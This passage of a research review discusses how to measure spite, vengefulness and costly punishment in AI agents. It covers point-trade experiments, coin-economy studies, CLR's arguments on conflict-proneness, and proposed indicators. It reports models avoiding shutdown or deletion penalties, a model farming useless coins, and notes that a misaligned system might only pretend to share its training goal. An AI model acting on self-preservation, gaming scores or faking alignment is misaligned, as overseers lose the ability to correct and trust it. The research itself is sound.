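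### Trading points for imaginary penalties

In the main experiment by Keeling and colleagues, the model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but choosing 3 also brought a stated amount of "pain". Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with penalties that could apply to an AI system: less computing hardware, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time.

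They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 times at each of 11 intensities. Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, five showed what the researchers call meaningful preference coherence, 17 showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped choosing 3 as soon as the deletion rating rose above zero, but its choices didn't change with the severity of a shutdown.

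The count of five is probably too low. A combination couldn't count as coherent if the model's choices reversed even slightly as the penalty increased, and small reversals can happen by chance in 50 runs. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to capability restrictions counts as weak even though the share of runs in which it chose 3 varied by 100 percentage points.

The models might have avoided shutdown only to keep earning points. When Mikaelson and colleagues told the models it was the final round, the results did not fit a pure strategy of maximising points, though they ran this version only ten times at each intensity.

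The larger problem is that these penalties are as imaginary as the points, since nobody deleted a model for choosing 3. A stable trade-off between points and deletion would show that the model ranks the two consistently in a prompt, but not that it would give up anything it could use.

Consistency is still a useful requirement. Suppose a model will give up at most 4 points for one extra tool call (one use of a search engine or another program) and at most 2 tool calls to punish a free rider. If the values it places on points and tool calls are stable, it should give up at most about 8 points for the same punishment. If it gives up 50, or refuses to give up even 1, we can't use points to measure how strongly it prefers to punish.

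### Coins that buy something

Points could matter more if a model can exchange them for something it already seeks out. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, built a virtual environment with four rooms of letters for Claude models to read. One room had letters on topics the model had expressed interest in, and the other three had criticism of the model, coding problems, and repetitive tasks, respectively.

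In one version, the model started with 200 coins and, after reading four letters, had to pay to enter rooms. The favourite room cost 20 coins and the criticism room cost 2. In another version, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The table shows the average number of letters the models read from each of these rooms over ten sessions.

| | Opus 4: favourite | Opus 4: criticism | Sonnet 4: favourite | Sonnet 4: criticism |
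|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coins | 4.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Paying to enter | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Earning coins | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Opus 4 still read most from its favourite room when that room cost ten times as much as the cheapest one. This suggests willingness to pay, though the price may not have limited it much. Even if Opus 4 had paid to enter again for every letter, the average session would have cost about 194 of its 200 coins. Tagliabue and Dung also acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save coins. Sonnet 4 read much less from its favourite room when it had to pay, but it also often got stuck repeating actions, so the price may not explain the whole drop.

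The results from the version with earnings partly contradict the sceptic. The coins bought nothing, but Sonnet 4 still switched to the criticism room, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins by walking in and out of it. Some models evidently pursue a score even when it has no use, so giving up points could be a loss for them, though not necessarily for other models.

For a punishment experiment, the coins should be scarcer. A model might have 40 coins, with each visit to its favourite room costing 20. If it spent 20 coins on deductions, it would lose one of its two visits. Researchers would first have to check that it chooses those visits when it can't punish anyone.

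### Costs in a real task

Punishment could also use up resources that a model needs for its work. Suppose four agents each have 20 tool calls to fix a software bug, and each can give up one call to remove three of another agent's. If agents fix the bug in 80 percent of runs with 20 calls and in 60 percent with 15, using five calls on punishment lowers an agent's chance of success by 20 percentage points.

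Making the agent give up calls it could use on its task is probably the best of the remedies, because developers train agents to complete tasks and researchers can measure the loss without asking the model about it. The model may also be less likely to suspect a test when it is doing ordinary work. But the agent loses nothing by giving up five calls if it succeeds as often with 15 as with 20. It may also misjudge how many calls it will need, and so punish without foreseeing the effect on its task. Reducing the agent's computing budget has the same weakness, since a model may not notice that it has less room to reason.

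Low punishment would be ambiguous too, because the agent might value its tool calls or might treat taking another agent's calls as sabotage. Offering the agent something harmless, such as a hint, in exchange for different numbers of tool calls would help tell these explanations apart.

### When a person bears the cost

When a model bargains for someone, its decisions can cost that person real money, even if the model doesn't value money. If it rejects a $2 offer, the person it represents loses $2. This doesn't settle whether other people would accept the rejection as punishment.

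Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked about 1,500 Americans how socially appropriate it would be for a human or a machine to reject various offers in an ultimatum game. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer. The researchers argued that a machine's rejection lacks social meaning, so they expected people to find it less appropriate than a human's. They found no significant difference overall (p = 0.17). For individual offers, the average ratings differed by at most about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

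In a separate British sample, participants rated eight of eleven possible ways to split money as less appropriate when a model made the split for someone.

These results suggest that people think a machine may enforce fairness even if it loses nothing by doing so. But Niszczota and Antoniou measured what people consider appropriate, not how they would react to a rejection or whether they would see it as punishment. The person who delegated the decision might also object to losing money over a principle that only the model applied.

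### Does it matter whether the model pays?

For many predictions, whether an agent has a stable disposition to punish matters more than whether punishing makes it lose something it values. An agent that deducts tokens from contributors in every group will harm those groups whether or not it values its own tokens. Tagliabue and Dung similarly think their experiments could interest safety researchers as a measure of behavioural tendencies, even if models have no welfare.

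This is a good reason to study punishment with made-up points. But two agents that behave identically in a game played for points may behave differently when punishing endangers their task. One may stop punishing, while the other continues and fails the task.

### Checks for a study

Before calling a model's punishment costly, researchers should check that:

- The model chooses more of the currency over less when nobody else is affected, without an instruction to maximise it.
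- It can correctly state what each option would cost itself and the target.
- The budget is tight enough that punishing leaves it with less of something it otherwise chooses, such as visits to a favourite room or completed tasks.
- Its choices respond to large price changes, including a version in which punishing is profitable. If its punishment doesn't change, its purchases of something harmless should.
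- The amount it will pay stays roughly the same when researchers reword the prompt, and fits what it pays in other currencies.

A model can fail these checks and still punish the same kinds of player every time. Researchers can then report a stable tendency to punish, but not how much the model would give up to do it.

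## Which punishment patterns would mark an AI agent as prone to conflict?

An agent that consistently punishes others might protect its group from free riders or draw it into a feud. An agent is prone to conflict if it has a lasting tendency to start or escalate harmful conflict, not merely a readiness to deter harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a UK charity, studies such tendencies because it worries that advanced AI systems could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, especially when they fight one another.

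### Spite, vengefulness and punitiveness

Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for CLR's experiments, defines three dispositions:

- Spite is a preference for frustrating other agents' preferences.
- Vengefulness is spite towards agents that the system believes have wronged or harmed it.
- Punitiveness is a tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers.

The spite discussed so far needs no provocation, but Taylor's definition is broader and counts vengefulness as a kind of spite. By that definition, an agent that harms only those who have harmed it is spiteful.

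Spite and vengefulness describe what an agent wants, while punitiveness describes what it does. A judge who gives every shoplifter ten years out of a sincere wish to deter theft is punitive but not vengeful. Someone can also want revenge but keep it proportionate, which makes them vengeful but not punitive. Taylor also counts something as a preference only if, in many kinds of situations, including ones unlike its training, the system chooses actions that it believes will bring about the outcome, so one deduction in one game can't establish spite.

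Taylor argues that researchers must distinguish punitiveness from norm enforcement and deterrence, which are desirable. The Center on Long-Term Risk also focuses on motives in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. It thinks AI agents should sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour to deter it, but not because they want the offender to suffer.

People often don't meet this standard. According to a review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), which CLR cites, people say they take revenge to deter others, but they base its severity more on the offence than on what would prevent future harm. An AI agent that punishes exactly as people do could therefore fail CLR's test.

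### Why spite could outlast failed alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. CLR asks what developers could still improve if alignment fails. It argues that preferences tend to last, because an agent will generally try to keep the ones it has. A system made less spiteful during training might therefore stay that way even if its other goals turned out badly. A system that became spiteful in training might also stay spiteful.

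CLR argues that spite makes agents readier to fight, because they mind destroying resources less and enjoy winning more. Suppose, for example, that two agents dispute 100 units of a resource. Fighting would destroy 40 units and give each agent an even chance of winning the other 60, so each can expect 30 units on average from a fight. If they care only about their own share, both prefer any split that gives each more than 30.

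Now suppose each agent also subtracts half of what the other gets. Fighting is then worth 30 − 15 = 15 to each of them, and a share of x units is worth:

x − 0.5 × (100 − x)

If two agents are dividing 100 units and each would get 30 from fighting, both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30, which is a range of 40 units. If each agent subtracts half of what the other gets from its own payoff, fighting is worth 15 to it, and a split is worth more than that only if it gives the agent more than 43.3 units. The range of splits that both prefer to fighting then shrinks to about 13 units. If each agent subtracts everything the other gets, no such split is left. Agents often don't know exactly what the other would accept, so a narrower range makes it easier to demand too much and end up in a fight.

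CLR describes four ways in which training could select for spite:

- **Commitment.** Opponents may give in to an agent that they expect to accept large losses in a fight. Training could then reward spite because of its effect on opponents.
- **Relative scoring.** If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own.
- **Imitation.** People often retaliate when it doesn't benefit them, and a model trained to copy them may learn to do the same.
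- **Faulty generalisation.** An agent may apply what it learned in training too broadly.

One of CLR's examples is the "grim trigger", a policy of punishing forever after a single offence. If every agent in training cooperates under this threat, no agent ever carries it out, so the damage it would do never shows up in training and the policy isn't corrected. An agent could therefore have a peaceful record in training and still respond to the first real offence it encounters with endless punishment.

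Developers could try some simple remedies, such as selecting agents on their absolute scores, replacing some zero-sum games in training, or filtering out human examples of pointless retaliation.

CLR isn't confident that any of this would work on a misaligned system. If motives that form early in training shape the final goals, developers have to predict both which motives will form and what goals they will turn into. If early motives don't matter much, a less competitive scoring rule might help, but not if the system only pretends to share the goal it's trained on. Reducing spite could also backfire, because an aligned AI that seems less spiteful may get worse offers from misaligned rivals. CLR expects this effect to be small and thinks reducing spite is only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

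The Center on Long-Term Risk's later *Model Persona Research Agenda* shifts the focus from measuring such dispositions to understanding and steering how they emerge. It also covers motives for causing suffering outside conflict, such as sadism.

### Dispositions from competition and from human data

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, reaches similar conclusions. It defines conflict as any outcome, among parties whose interests are partly opposed, that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. By this definition, a public goods group in which nobody contributes is in conflict even if nobody punishes anyone.

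Hammond and colleagues describe two sources of conflict-prone dispositions in AI agents. The first is competition, which plausibly favoured vengefulness, aggression and risk-seeking in human evolution and could do the same among AI agents if developers select them on relative performance or give them opposed objectives. The second is human data, which could pass on biases such as the "fixed-pie error" of assuming that one side in a negotiation can gain only what the other loses. An agent with this bias could punish a partner for doing well, even if the agent itself had lost nothing.

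They accept that groups often need members who are willing to punish defectors. But they call vengefulness a crude way to do this and prefer punishments calibrated to avoid unnecessary losses.

This agreement with CLR isn't independent support, because Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the survey, was affiliated with CLR and advised Taylor on the measurement agenda. The main causal claim also needs testing, since Hammond and colleagues list as an open question whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than those rewarded for absolute performance.

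### Eight indicators

The experiments on people and models suggest eight things to measure. The table shows what to expect from an agent that enforces a norm of contributing and from one that is prone to conflict. It also lists the main alternative explanation for a pattern that looks conflict-prone.

| Indicator | Enforcement | Conflict-proneness | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it targets | Low contributors, so the targeting slope is negative | High contributors, or everyone alike | It misunderstood what the points do |
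| Whether it punishes its punishers | Only if they punished it unfairly | Even if it was free riding | It couldn't tell why it lost tokens |
| Retaliation rate | Well below 1 | Near or above 1 | It wants a reputation that prevents attacks |
| Proportion to the offence | More for worse offences, and about enough to remove the gain | Far more than that, or the maximum for any offence | It catches few offences, so each penalty has to be larger |
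| Response to price | Punishes less as the price rises | Pays almost any price | Points mean nothing to it |
| Punishment that cannot deter | Little or none | As much as when it can deter | Habit, or a suspicion that someone is watching |
| Whether it stops once the other complies | Stops within a round or two | Continues | It didn't notice the change or doubts that it will last |
| The group's net result | Higher earnings, given enough rounds | Lower earnings | Its partners would have quarrelled or cooperated anyway |

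Retaliating against a fair punishment and continuing to punish someone who has complied are probably the most useful warning signs, because neither does much to enforce a norm. An experimenter can test for both with a scripted partner. To test for the second, the partner might contribute nothing for five rounds and then 20 tokens in each of the next five. An agent that deducts 3 points from the partner every round has ignored the partner's compliance. The group's net result is the least informative indicator, because it depends so much on the other players.

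Proportion is hard to judge because it depends on how often the agent detects offences. Four deduction points cancel the gain from free riding in the standard game, but an agent that detects only one offence in four would have to deduct 16 points for each one it detects to deter free riding. Sixteen points would be excessive if every contribution were visible.

Some models may also distinguish little between mild and serious offences. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared people and models on how the strength of an observer's emotions predicts whether the observer acts against a norm violator, for example by gossiping, confronting the person or telling an authority. Among people, the probability of acting rose gradually with the strength of the emotion. Several models were almost certain to act even when the emotion was moderate. This suggests a low threshold for enforcement, but it isn't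 evidence of punitiveness, because the measure doesn't distinguish gossip from physical confrontation.

Two of the rows would also flag many ordinary people, including the cooperators who paid a high price to punish defectors in Falk and colleagues' experiment and the men who paid for hidden punishment in Crockett and colleagues' study. Some models resemble people in this respect. Li and Shirado's prompt for the victim's version described a game that ended with the penalty, so the partner had no later round in which to behave better, but DeepSeek-V3 still punished in most runs. Such punishment is a reason for concern only if other indicators also suggest that the model is prone to conflict.

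### Same spending, opposite verdicts

In this invented example, two agents, X and Y, each take two tests in which one token buys one deduction point. In the targeting test, the agent plays ten rounds with three scripted partners, who always contribute 0, 10 and 20 tokens respectively. In the retaliation test, the agent and one partner both contribute fully for 20 rounds, and the partner deducts 2 points from the agent in only ten of these rounds.

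| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Points per round for the partner who gives 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Points per round for the partner who gives 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Points per round for the partner who gives 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Points sent back after receiving none | 0 | 0 |
| Points sent back after receiving 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total spent | 50 tokens | 50 tokens |
| Targeting slope | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Retaliation rate | 0.5 | 1.5 |

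On these figures, X looks like an enforcer and Y looks prone to conflict, even though they spend the same amount on punishment. X punishes free riders, but not excessively, since its 3 points remove 9 of the 12 tokens that the free rider gained. Y spares the free rider and punishes the most generous partner. At their retaliation rates, a feud between two copies of X would die out, while two copies of Y would escalate until one ran out of tokens.

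Each verdict still depends on whether the agent understood the rules. Y may think that points are gifts, in which case it would be rewarding the most generous partner and returning 3 points for 2 out of gratitude. This one misunderstanding would explain both of Y's warning signs, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The experimenter can check by asking Y who ends up with fewer tokens after a deduction.

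X may be punishing free riders for being ahead, since they earn the most in this game. To test this, the experimenter could give the full contributor a windfall of 30 tokens. If X starts deducting from that partner, it is responding to earnings and not only to low contributions.

### Where the indicators could mislead

An agent that never punishes would show no warning signs in most of the table, but it isn't necessarily cooperative. It may be a free rider, or it may keep contributing while others exploit it. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism for this reason. People are unlikely to deploy an agent that anyone can exploit. The foundation also lists punitiveness as a disposition that can promote cooperation or conflict, depending on the context.

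The indicators can account for this if researchers measure contributions and exploitability separately. Taylor proposes investigating whether training a peaceful agent to resist exploitation might make it punitive.

A more serious objection is that deterrence may depend on a reputation for retaliation. If others know that Y sends back 3 points for every 2 it receives, they may never punish it, so Y may never have to retaliate. A lower rate might invite attacks. CLR's own account of spite as a commitment device relies on the same logic.

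But a reputation deters only those who know about it. CLR expects other agents to respond little to changes in how spiteful an AI is, partly because they may not know what determines its preferences. And Y retaliates against any deduction, so its reputation would also protect it from fair punishment if it became a free rider. A threat to return one point for each unfair deduction, and none for a fair one, would deter attacks with less risk of a feud. Whether such a mild threat deters enough needs to be tested, and probably depends on the opponents.

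Reputation also complicates the row on punishment that cannot deter. An agent may adopt a policy for its overall benefits and then follow it even when a particular punishment no longer helps. CLR acknowledges that such policies might be desirable in principle but difficult to train. A last-round deduction could therefore come from commitment to such a policy or from a wish for revenge. Varying whether the partner could have known the agent's policy before acting could help tell these apart. A commitment meant to deter has no point if the partner could not have known about it, whereas a vengeful agent should punish either way.

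Prompts can also change the result, as personas did for Cross and colleagues' agents and the word used for deductions did for Teo's models. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), researchers asked a model to explain an employee's decision about whether to report colleagues. The model named a competitive motive in at most 1 percent of its answers. Adding one sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised the share to between 55 and 93 percent, depending on the scenario. Adding an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair left it at 7 percent or less.

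That experiment tested the motives a model attributes to a character, not how the model behaves, but it shows that one sentence about a grievance can have a large effect. Taylor recommends checking whether small changes in wording alter a measurement, and a single prompt is not enough to establish a lasting tendency. Still, researchers shouldn't dismiss a result just because a prompt can reverse it. An agent that turns vengeful whenever its instructions mention an old dispute could be dangerous in negotiations between companies with a history of disputes.

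The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that behaviour in a game for 20 tokens may not predict behaviour in a conflict between powerful AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons for doubt. Simple games leave out much of what matters in real situations, and models respond to irrelevant details of the wording. They may know these famous games from training or recognise that they are being tested. Current models also pursue goals too inconsistently for us to treat every cooperative choice as a strategy. Developers have trained them to be helpful and harmless, so their behaviour may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes.

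Taylor concedes that researchers can't simulate high-stakes conflict well enough to check their predictions, and may never be able to. Taylor proposes looking instead for measurements that predict behaviour across all the contexts researchers can check. For example, Y's retaliation rate would be more credible if it predicted how Y responds when another agent cuts Y's computing budget. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly suggests measuring separate properties, including spite, third-party sanctioning and exploitability, in many tasks. Researchers could then use games to test whether those properties predict what happens in a group.

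This programme is reasonable, but it provides only indirect evidence about the cases that worry CLR most, because an agent could pass every small test and still behave differently once winning would give it lasting power. A bad result is more useful than a good one, since an agent that already escalates over a few tokens gives us a specific reason not to trust it when the stakes are higher.

Results for one model don't carry over to others either. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best predictor of a model's cooperation was the company that made it. Low cooperation isn't the same as being prone to conflict, but differences this large are a good reason to measure each model separately.

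### What the October 2026 battery measures

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides materials for measuring 28 tendencies in AI systems, including risk aversion, the need for power, five personality traits and ten values. The battery doesn't include spite, vengefulness or punitiveness.

Each tendency has a scale from −3 to +3, and each question gives the agent a goal and three options. One option serves the goal, another expresses the tendency but undermines the goal, and the third is wrong for an unrelated reason. In an example from the scoring guide for cooperativeness, an AI anaesthesiologist must decide whether to send a surgeon the patient's heart-rate data. Refusing in order to stay independent, even though the patient will die, indicates strong non-cooperativeness.

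Low cooperativeness on this scale therefore means working alone, which Romero and colleagues call "siloing", rather than harming others out of malice. A vengeful agent that cooperates until someone provokes it could score as highly cooperative.

Other scales come closer to measuring spite. Competitiveness is a preference for relative advantage, which could motivate an agent to reduce a rival's earnings. Altruism means valuing what others gain, so a spiteful agent should score low on it, but a selfish agent should too. The battery also covers narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but an agent can manipulate people for its own benefit without wanting them to be worse off.

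So far, Romero and colleagues have tested only whether the questions match the scoring guides. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions and labelled each with the range of scores at which an agent should choose the option that serves the goal. GPT-5.1 then judged the range for each question without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two ranges were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2 percent of the questions, but matched exactly for only 30.5 percent. For psychopathy, exact matches fell to 6.2 percent. Romero and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't measure any AI system's tendencies, and that there are no correct answers to check the ranges against.

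They invite others to add missing tendencies, and vengefulness could fit the format. An agent whose goal is to process 50 files might have the option of spending an hour blocking a rival that reported it last week. Blocking the rival wouldn't help process the files, so choosing it would suggest spite or vengefulness. A second version without the earlier report would help distinguish the two. But separate multiple-choice questions can't measure a retaliation rate or show whether an agent stops once its partner complies, because both require several rounds with a partner that responds.
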